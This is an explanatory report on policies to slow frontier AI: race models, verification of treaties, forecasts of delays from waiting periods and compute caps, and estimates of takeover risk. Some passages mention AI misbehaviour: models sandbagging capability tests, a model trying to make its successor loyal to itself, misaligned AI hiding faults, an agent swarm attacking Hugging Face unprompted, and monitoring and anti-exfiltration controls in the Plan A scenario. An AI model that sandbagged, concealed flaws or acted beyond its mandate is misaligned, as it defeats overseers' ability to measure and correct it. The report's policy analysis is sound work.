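on average to reach the rival. With slower news, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. With faster news, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, though each would rather stop second, so they may go too far while each waits for the other.

Fifteen years is far more forgiving than the seven months in the earlier illustration, mainly because the hazard is nearly seven times as high and stopping removes it completely. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that much depends on the assumption that stopping removes the hazard. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, firms respond to how fast the hazard is growing rather than how high it is. A severe but constant hazard would then not stop the race, because stopping would not reduce it.

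### Doubts about the rival

So far, each firm knows that its rival is rational and wants to stop if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. With the same numbers and an average news delay of two years, there are three cases:

- If a firm thinks its rival is less than 9% likely to be rational, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
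- Between 9% and 17%, two rational firms may stop together immediately or race forever, because neither is willing to go first.
- Above 17%, it can pay to stop first. If each firm considers the other 50% likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

These thresholds are low because the danger is extreme, so even a small chance that the rival will also stop is worth a lot.

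Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can also make cooperation harder. If the chance that the rival is rational is about 8%, firms can agree to stop on the same day when news takes more than 2.3 years on average. With faster news, each is tempted to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. Cooperation becomes possible again only when news takes less than about seven months, because the risk of stopping first is then small enough to accept. If the chance that the rival is rational is above about 12%, there is no such gap between the delays that allow cooperation. The result is a weak argument against monitoring in general, but it shows why partial monitoring may disappoint two rivals who deeply distrust each other.

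### Two countries and a shrinking window

Another difficulty for an agreement between countries is that computing power keeps growing during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the model of the takeoff period to a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's methods, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. The 12-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project, and 81% is the value at which the model reproduces it.

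Suppose that both countries pause and either may secretly resume. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. If c is the chance of discovery, cheating does not pay when

c × 1.0 + (1 − c) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

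so c must be at least 32%. With 12 months to discover the follower's cheating, inspections that would find it after 31 months on average are enough.

Cost also limits inspections, because no country will pay more for them than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed price, spending that much gives inspectors a 32% chance of discovery only if they have at least 6.9 months.

The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during the pause, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. Its growing stock of chips would let it catch up in 8.6 months after one year of compliance and in 5.7 months after two. The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year pause in its Plan A.

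| Change to Gan's main example | Month until which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Leader expects 55% of control after a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |
| Follower also matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
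| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. If inspections cost half as much, these two countries could begin an agreement.

Gan calls these payoffs and costs illustrative, and the 18.9-month figure depends heavily on them. They assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, while the scenario behind the model implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather let a cheater win than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible until after 6.1 months of safety research. The agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the agreement is worth less to both sides and lasts only a few days. A higher risk therefore helps the agreement last only up to a point, because the punishment for cheating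 is a dangerous race.

Preventing cheating takes much more monitoring than making it unprofitable does. At the lowest level of inspection that makes cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Keeping its chance of success below 10% would require more than three times as many inspections as the two countries are willing to pay for, even at the start.

In Gan's scenario, a joint one-year pause lowers the global risk from 80% to 27% if it holds, and a two-year pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period. If the other country's development remains dangerous afterwards, the risk after a two-year pause is 79%.

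Restraint by the leader alone can increase the danger. The common rule for three domestic laboratories would let a foreign follower overtake them after about 14 months. In Gan's examples, a monthly risk cap on the leader raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and a rule that research must use older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when systems are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, with equally dangerous systems but less safety knowledge.

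### Punishment that comes too late

Under the grim trigger in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that discovers cheating races forever. This denies both firms the benefits of restraint, so both would gain by forgiving the offence and starting again. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing is the best reply to a rival that races, but not that the firms would refuse a new agreement. If a cheater expects forgiveness, the threat deters much less. The firms in their model also never mistake compliance for cheating, whereas with real tests and inspections a single false alarm could start a permanent race.

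Gan also assumes that every report of cheating is true and leaves out renegotiation. But Gan notes that regular renewal could make cooperation easier by giving each side more to lose. The calculation counts only the resources that inspections use. Governments may object more to the risk that inspectors learn their military secrets, which would make the agreement harder to reach than the calculation implies.

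A threat to race in response does not deter a party that can win before the other side reacts. In the two-firm illustration, a firm that could cheat without ever facing a response would hold back only if the yearly hazard were at least 50%. Even a hazard that high might not restrain a firm that could win outright, since it could then stop racing and limit its exposure. If restraint is worth 5 and victory 10, cheating has a higher expected value than restraint whenever the chance of winning without a disaster exceeds one half.

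How far ahead a cheater must get to win therefore matters as much as how quickly others notice. For two equal countries, Gan finds that no amount of monitoring is enough if a cheater wins just by passing its rival. If winning takes six months' worth of full-speed progress, the assumed price of inspections still prevents the agreement from starting. The agreement can hold until month 12.4 if winning takes 12 months' worth, and until month 22.8 if the cheater must complete the whole takeoff period.

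In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader but then has nobody to copy. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it completes the takeoff period first, at month 39.6. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to coerce the leader. If a temporary lead is enough to win, the agreement has to stop forbidden work from starting. Plan A tries to do this by having inspectors count chips and by allowing training only in audited data centres, so a cheater would need chips and a data centre unknown to the inspectors.

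## Forecasts of how much time a slowdown would buy

An agreement may delay advanced AI by more or less time than its terms suggest, even if everyone keeps it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law under which frontier companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He also said that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait and had postponed a large training run by at least six weeks. The next day, Lifland (2026) published estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He estimated that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. He also estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff period, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

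### Forecasts with and without a slowdown

In a forecast of when AI will arrive, the median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown in AI progress. In August 2026, its team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030 for the "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people forecast when a system will actually appear, so their dates should already allow for any chance they see that a law or treaty will slow development.

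Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI developed at full speed would arrive in 2029, with every day of that year equally likely, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays it by two years. The mean arrival date moves by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years, or about seven months. The median moves by less than three months, from the beginning of July to the middle of September. All the delayed cases fall in 2031, so 70% of the probability stays in 2029, and the total reaches 50% when 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of that year has passed. If the chance of a slowdown were 60%, the median would move to March 2031.

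The table shows the effect of the same 30% chance on other forecasts.

| When AI would arrive at full speed | Which cases the slowdown affects | Shift in the mean | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any day of a single year, equally likely | 30% at random | 7.2 months | 2.6 months |
| Any day of the next ten years, equally likely | 30% at random | 7.2 months | 7.2 months |
| Same chance every year, 50% within three years | 30% at random | 7.2 months | 8.4 months |
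| Any day of the next ten years, equally likely | Arrival within three years | 7.2 months | None |

The last row assumes that governments act only if progress is alarmingly fast. AI that would have arrived within three years then arrives two to five years from now. Because that is no later than the five-year median, a forecaster can account for this kind of slowdown without changing the median.

Adding a policy's full delay to a median that already allows for the policy counts part of the delay twice. In the second row, the median is 5 years away at full speed and 5.6 years away with a 30% chance of a slowdown. If the slowdown became certain, the median would be 7 years away, but adding the 2-year delay to 5.6 would give 7.6.

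Lifland's estimates also depend on assumptions. For the 60-90 day wait, he assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes the obstacles to any AI law. After the November elections, Democrats have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If the waiting rule had a one-in-five chance of becoming law, its expected delay to the last stage of AI development would be less than a month.

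### How a waiting period delays AI

In the AI Futures Model, an AI's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the software uses that power. Improving the software takes human and AI researchers and computing power for experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. During a waiting period, a company keeps its staff and chips but has to work with older AI. If its research computing power is capped, it can run fewer experiments and fewer copies of its AI researchers, and it can do less training.

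Lifland estimates how long a slowdown would delay two milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is the end of the takeoff period, when AI could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Length of the wait | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
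|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-90 days | About 2 months | 3.5-5 months |

It may seem odd that a wait can delay AI by more than its own length. But companies would observe it again with every new model, and each delay makes the next generation of AI researchers late as well. A simplified calculation, which is not the project's, shows the size of this effect. Suppose research speeds up by 10% a month because of better AI. Researchers who must use models two months old then need about 20% longer for everything they do. Over the whole period, these losses add up to roughly

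delay = L × ln(A),

where L is the length of the wait and A is the factor by which better AI speeds up research between the start of the rule and the milestone. If A is 2, a 14-day wait delays the milestone by about 10 days. If A is 10, the delay is 32 days. If new models are no better at research than old ones, A is 1 and the wait delays nothing, however long it lasts.

Lifland's estimates of two and four weeks for the 14-day wait correspond to an A of about 2.7 at full automation and 7.4 at the end of the takeoff period. The formula somewhat overstates the effect of longer waits, because a two-month-old model is less out of date when progress is slower. It also ignores the growing supply of chips, which lets companies make up some of the lost time.

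A rule may also have no effect because of gaps in what it covers. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. The estimates come from a model in which rules have no such gaps, so they are closer to the most that a wait of each length could achieve than to what a real law would achieve.

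### Why postponing a training run saves so little

The run Anthropic postponed is for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to Tech Trenches, the company moved the run's start from November to January to improve security and alignment work. Lifland's estimate of two or three days is about 6% of the six weeks.

The likely reason is that research continued during the delay, since Anthropic could still run experiments, improve its existing models and use them to write code. When pretraining starts, it can use any better methods found during those weeks, so the resulting model should be better than the one planned for November. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the delay. A company whose next advance depended entirely on the postponed run would lose closer to the full six weeks, at least until the new model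 was ready.

The postponement may still be worthwhile for security, since a thief who stole the new model would gain its capabilities. But Lifland considers it less useful for gaining time than a 14-day wait kept in force throughout the takeoff period. A standing rule affects every generation of models instead of delaying one input once.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Lifland describes his estimates for the 60-90 day wait as the medians of wide distributions, so the delay could be much shorter. In a modified version of the model, if research computing power falls to a tenth and stays there, takeoff lasts about six times as long as it would if computing power merely stopped growing. The 80% range is from 3.5 to 8 times, mostly because nobody is sure how fast software is improving today.

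The estimates for waiting periods depend above all on how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.) METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If better AI doubled the speed of research over a year, researchers limited to models 75 days old would work about 13% more slowly than with the newest ones. The slowdown would be about 5% if research became 1.3 times as fast over the year, and about 20% if it became 3 times as fast.

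METR's finding is good evidence that a waiting period would already have some effect, but weaker evidence about the later stages, where the model's largest delays occur. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* concludes that there is evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but that less is known about how much this would speed up AI.

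### Limits on research computing power

The AI Futures Project's larger estimate is for a cap on the share of computing power that companies use for research to make models more capable, which Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, the rapid advance they expect once AI improves itself. In their example, a reallocation slightly milder than this cap cuts a company's share for this research from 64% to 19% and raises its share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. The company could earn money from the computing power it moved out of research, which makes a cap easier to accept than a shutdown.

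Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% leaves research with less than a quarter of its original computing power. If the company's total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, research regains the original amount in a little over a year. That delay is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, but the calculation is crude. It ignores that researchers keep what they already know, which shortens the delay, and that they get better AI later, which lengthens it. In Gan's model, halving the research share lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.1, and a cut of this size would add about nine months.

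A cap on the share of computing power used for research is much weaker than a cap on the amount, because companies keep adding chips. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, a fixed 15% share allows four times as much research computing after a year as at the start. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a limit of 10% of what companies were spending on research computing at the end of 2026, or even zero, which would not rise as companies bought more chips.

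In a rival model, slower growth in computing power causes a far longer delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and assumes that software improves only through experiments that use computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, the length of these tasks also grows half as fast, so a level of ability that was two years away would be four years away. The assumption about software rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more chips. If one is possible, limiting the supply of chips would delay progress much less, and having companies wait before using new models for research would be more valuable.

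Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider compute caps about as good as waiting periods (deployment lags) or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. They would combine the two if politics allowed it, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period has longer-term benefits. Otherwise, they would choose whichever is easier to achieve. They also discuss a freeze, which would bar companies from using any model above a fixed level of ability for AI research. A freeze gets stricter over time because the gap between the permitted models and the best ones keeps growing.

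A waiting period sacrifices little if fears of runaway progress are mistaken. The AI Futures Project pointed out in August that a waiting period slows AI most when takeoff is fast, and that people who doubt AI will greatly accelerate research should expect it to change little. A cap, by contrast, takes computing power from research whether takeoff is fast or slow. If takeoff is slow, the company has given up most of its research budget to prevent an acceleration that would not have happened anyway.

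Both kinds of rule require checking how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even waiting periods need these checks, because a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. In a supplement to the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company under a 15% cap could do research with 21%. At a doubling time of six months, this would shorten the year of delay by about three months.

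### Whose arrival the rule delays

These estimates cover the leading American companies, and delaying them does not always delay the first such AI worldwide. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind. Some of their progress comes from following American companies closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models, and without this they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

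If a cap delayed American companies by 12 months and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese developers would reach advanced AI first, and the world would gain only six or seven months. If Chinese developers depend on new American models and methods to keep up, they would slow down too, and the world might gain the full year. The 60-90 day wait would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which is shorter than the American lead in either case.

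ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs such as computing power to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the previous one, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power falls behind by less than that share suggests. This helps the United States keep its lead, but it also means that a cap would delay AI progress less.

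### When a pause ends

The time gained by a pause can be lost afterwards because of overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute would cause unusually rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the limit must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must then be able to get most of the way back to where they would have been without the limit.

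Suppose all capability research stops for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period while computing power quadruples, and companies then return to their racing share. Under Gan's equations, the rest of the takeoff takes about 11 months instead of 18. The pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months, and companies develop the most dangerous systems in much less time than they would have without it. If the limit were instead relaxed gradually, so that research resumed at its old speed, the pause would delay the end by the full 12 months.

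A waiting period leaves less of an overhang, because the company keeps using its chips and has no stockpile of new ones to switch on when the rule ends. But if it had a much better model that it could not yet use for research, ending the rule suddenly would immediately upgrade its AI researchers. The AI Futures Project worries most about international agreements, which could last long enough for large amounts of unused computing power, which it calls "dry tinder", to build up. Its international plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this.

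Some people fear that development would not recover from a pause. The forum user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on an investment boom that would be hard to restart. If investors left, progress would depend on gradual improvements in chips, and a short pause could cause a very long delay. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of an extremely long stop low, because people would be unlikely to forget a technology as useful as its supporters expect. The two views are compatible if investors stay away for several years and then return, whereas a forecast of a few months' delay assumes that they never leave.

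A waiting period is less likely to cause such a break, because companies could still sell their newest models. A cap would even direct more computing power to customers. A full pause on new models gives investors more reason to doubt future revenue, especially if nobody knows when it will end.

### Delay early or late in takeoff

Two policies that delay the last milestone by the same amount may add time at different stages. In the table above, the 60-90 day wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months and the end of takeoff by a further one and a half to three months. These figures are approximate because subtracting medians is not strictly valid. A fixed cap on research adds most of its time earlier, when systems are less capable.

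The AI Futures Project considers extra time more valuable late in takeoff, when moving too fast is more dangerous and capable AI can help with safety research, as in Bostrom's argument for pausing once AGI exists. In Gan's model, however, by month 17 of the race it is too late to slow down.

A company also has to recognise the right moment to stop. Under what Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and stops if it cannot. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. Someone could also steal a dangerous model, or the methods for making one, before the company stopped. Westover prefers immediate limits, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research.

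The AI Futures Project had argued for safety cases in August, saying that a good version would add time when it matters most. Westover objects mainly that nobody yet knows how to do this well. The auditors would be under great pressure to approve the next model and would have no established method for telling whether it was safe. Both arguments are sound, and they favour different rules because a later delay is more valuable but less certain to happen.

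*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that an early pause which ends before the critical period may add no time to that period, or may even shorten it, as in the overhang example above. It recommends limits that regulators can tighten or relax as they learn more. The AI Futures Project's members agreed in August that companies should slow down sharply once they reach the Automated Coder. They disagreed about whether to slow down sharply right away. Some expected clear benefits and others expected little or none, but all supported a moderate trial to gain experience. Such a trial might be worthwhile even if it delayed progress by only a few days, because it would show whether auditors can enforce a stricter rule later.

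### Testing the estimates

The date the Automated Coder arrives will not show whether the estimates are right. The project's own medians for that date are up to three years apart, so a two-week delay caused by a rule could not be detected from the date alone. A direct test would give similar research teams the same tasks, some with the newest AI model and others with one 14 or 75 days older. If the teams with older models were just as fast, waiting periods would delay progress less than Lifland estimates. If they fell further behind with each generation, the forecasting model's explanation of why a wait has more effect later would probably be correct, and a larger gap than it predicts would mean a longer delay.

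Anthropic's 14-day experiment could provide some of this evidence if the company measured how much research slowed down and shared the results with outsiders. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original date of the postponed training run, so outsiders can't verify even the length of that delay.

The forecast for a cap would be easier to test because the predicted effect is larger. If progress hardly slowed in the first six months after research lost three quarters of its computing power, the estimate of a year's delay would be too high. Progress might continue because researchers short of chips would look for more efficient methods that they had neglected while chips were plentiful. Some of those methods would also work on larger systems, so the delay could shrink further when the cap ended.

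The AI Futures Project recommends that auditors measure the ability of companies' internal models and that regulators adjust the limits accordingly. Regulators could then tighten limits that proved too weak, instead of relying on one forecast made before the limits took effect. Companies might train their models to do badly on these tests to make progress look slower than it was. The project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and checking whether hidden abilities appeared.

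## Estimates of how much risk a slowdown would remove

Forecasters have to rely on judgement to estimate how much danger a delay would remove, because nobody has measured the rate of safety progress. But they can start from data on chips and software when estimating how long a rule would delay AI.

### From 75% to 40%

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project gives an example in which the American government limits the existential risk that each AI company may run. In the example, outside assessors expect the takeoff period to last 18 months at full speed and to carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. They think the limit could lower the risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project offers these numbers only "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

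With three companies at the frontier, the project equates the 40% with an average of roughly 1% per company per month. The combined hazard is 0.03 a month, which adds up to a 40% risk after 17 months, about the length of takeoff at full speed. But the limit should lengthen takeoff. If takeoff lasted 30 months, 1% a month would add up to a 59% risk, and each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. A regulator therefore can't set the total risk with a monthly limit without also knowing how many months takeoff will last.

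The project admits that even a 1% risk per month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate. Companies might still struggle to meet the 1% limit because their systems would be changing so fast.

Part of the expected reduction comes from the extra time for safety research, and the rest from changes in how companies behave. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the limit would give the company a reason to withdraw the model rather than just slow down. Companies might also agree to use AI designs that are safer but ten times less efficient. A delay without such measures would probably not lower the risk all the way to 40%.

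The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. An early sign might be that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, and a late sign might be that a billion people are dead. The project prefers early signs because governments may lose the power to intervene long before the late ones appear, but it expects more disagreement about the early ones. Two assessors with different definitions could therefore report different risks for the same company even if they expect the same events.

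The same proposal refers to separate estimates for racing at full speed and for the United States using its lead for safety. The project considers the second scenario substantially safer.

### Plans that depend on political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts scenarios by how much people are willing to do about misalignment risk. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support. Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort.

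According to an AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's post, the estimated risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Although Plan A is the safest, Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the outcome depends on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

The project's example and Greenblatt's figures each imply a rate of safety progress. A third rate follows from an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the United States and China carry out the project's ten-year plan.

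| Comparison | Extra time | Change in risk | Implied fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed and the government limit, in the project's example | About 1 year | 75% to 40% | 47% |
| Greenblatt's Plan E and Plan A | About 10 years | 75% to 7% | 21% |
| The government limit and the project's ten-year plan | About 9 further years | 40% to 15% | 10% |

The one year in the first row is the longest delay the project thinks domestic rules can achieve before China catches up. A shorter delay would imply a higher rate. On these numbers, the first year of delay removes nearly half the risk, and each later year removes about a tenth of what remains. That pattern would fit Bostrom's view that researchers solve the easier problems first. But the last row is weak evidence for the pattern, because it comes from subtracting one person's estimate from a group's made-up example, and the two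 use different definitions of catastrophe. Greenblatt's abstract gives no separate risks for Plans B, C and D, which would have shown whether early years remove more risk.

If the risk today is 75% and the loss from waiting is mortality of 2.5% a year, the waiting rule gives a best delay of about 5 years at the first rate and 9 years at the second. If the loss is instead an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, the best delays are 10 and 22 years. Anyone who accepts the 75% risk and either rate should therefore want several years of delay, even if they care only about people alive today.

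The rates probably overstate how much risk time alone removes. Plan E differs from Plan A in effort as well as time, and ten years in which nobody did safety research would not bring the risk down to 7%. Selection can also exaggerate the effect of a slowdown. Suppose that racing carries a 30% risk under competent governments and a 60% risk under incompetent ones, and that only competent governments agree to slow down, which lowers their risk to 20%. A forecaster who compares the governments that race with those that slow down will see a drop from 60% to 20%, although the slowdown removed only 10 percentage points. Greenblatt defines the plans by political will, so this problem applies directly to comparisons between them.

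### Putting off superintelligence until 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The project calls this Plan A and recommends it rather than predicting it. Its authors see a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen, one of the authors, says development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

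In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who wrote small parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself, describes how the decade would pass. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips to data centres that both can inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans.

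Millions or billions of these AIs then work on alignment, but nobody trusts them at first. They run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and human testers keep trying to break the security. Researchers use the AIs' work to build systems that will do honest research with less supervision, and repeat the process until they can be very confident that an AI is aligned. Around 2040, governments give such AIs the final say over actions like launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. Alexander would delay superintelligence until 2100 if the aligned AIs asked for more time.

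People would get many of AI's benefits during the delay. In the scenario, human-level AI cures various diseases, and the economy grows by double-digit or triple-digit percentages a year. AI also takes most white-collar jobs, and the American government pays every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander calls this part a pleasant fantasy.

Even a modest version would change the calculations, because the waiting rule assumes no benefits from AI before the launch. If human-level AI halved mortality during the delay, the best wait at Greenblatt's rate would grow from about 9 years to 11. The plan would then do much less harm than a ban on all AI progress for the same period.

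Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than a decade or two. Treaties break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country that hid the missing 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence in secret after somewhat more than a decade. Like Bostrom, Alexander expects better technology to make dangerous systems possible on ordinary computers, and other dangers to add up during the delay.

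### What critics say about the plan

On the forum where the AI Futures Project announced the plan, one commenter objected that it mainly restricts data centres. If researchers can still publish new methods, somebody may discover one that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The commenter would punish the spread of such knowledge, as the United States does with nuclear secrets. A defender of the plan replied that it does try to slow research on methods, and that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. Secrecy might not help much either, because if American and Chinese officials both learned of a very efficient method, either government could use it without the other noticing.

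Another critic doubted that regulators could manage the work. In the critic's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes too little about a new technique that makes its AI slightly smarter. The American agency has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about bias and environmental harm. By the time it reaches the Indian regulator, rivals have copied the technique, and no government wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement. A month later, tests suggest that the technique makes AI more likely to scheme. The critic thought rules of this kind could slow research on methods by no more than half. If nothing else held AI back, a one-year takeoff would then last two years instead of ten, and the plan would leave far more than a 15% risk.

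The critic favored destroying much of the chip supply, including the factories and the machines that make the most advanced chips. Rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not restart immediately if the agreement broke down. Plan A's proponents conceded that this approach might be as good as their plan or better. They mainly worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be much more powerful if nobody else had many. The critic answered that spies would probably find the project and that chips wear out after about five years.

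Both versions work only if countries comply with what they agreed. One commenter argued that fear of AI would lead countries to agree on a lower limit but not to respect it, since each could still gain power by exceeding it.

A reader of the project's announcement objected that a president who believed superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous would probably not leave it with private companies, and might nationalise them. A president who didn't believe this would have no reason to make a deal with China. Plan A therefore needs a government that believes the warning but still lets the companies carry on, which is possible but makes the plan less likely to be adopted.

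### Amodei's extra year or two

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for a shorter delay, saying that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

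Two developments persuaded Amodei to slow down. AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei's follow-up two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes careful developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

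Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that reducing the risks to a very low level would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Kokotajlo says the work takes so long because a capable but misaligned AI may hide its faults until it no longer needs to, so developers can't simply fix each failure as it appears. He adds that they may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some of their training.

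At the example rate of a 47% reduction a year, two years would cut a 75% risk to 21%, which is much lower but still not very small. Reducing it to 1% would take about seven years, even if every year achieved as much as the first. Starting from a 5% risk, it would take less than three. Amodei and Lifland might therefore agree on what proportion of the risk a year removes and still disagree on how many years are needed.

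They also disagree on how to deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei would also seek coordination with China, but according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and stop its developers from stealing American models or training on their outputs. Both accept that the United States should not fall behind. Lifland's pause would use up the American lead during negotiations, and since that lead is about a year, the two countries would have to reach a deal quickly. Amodei's approach protects the lead, but China has less reason to trust the United States while American development continues.

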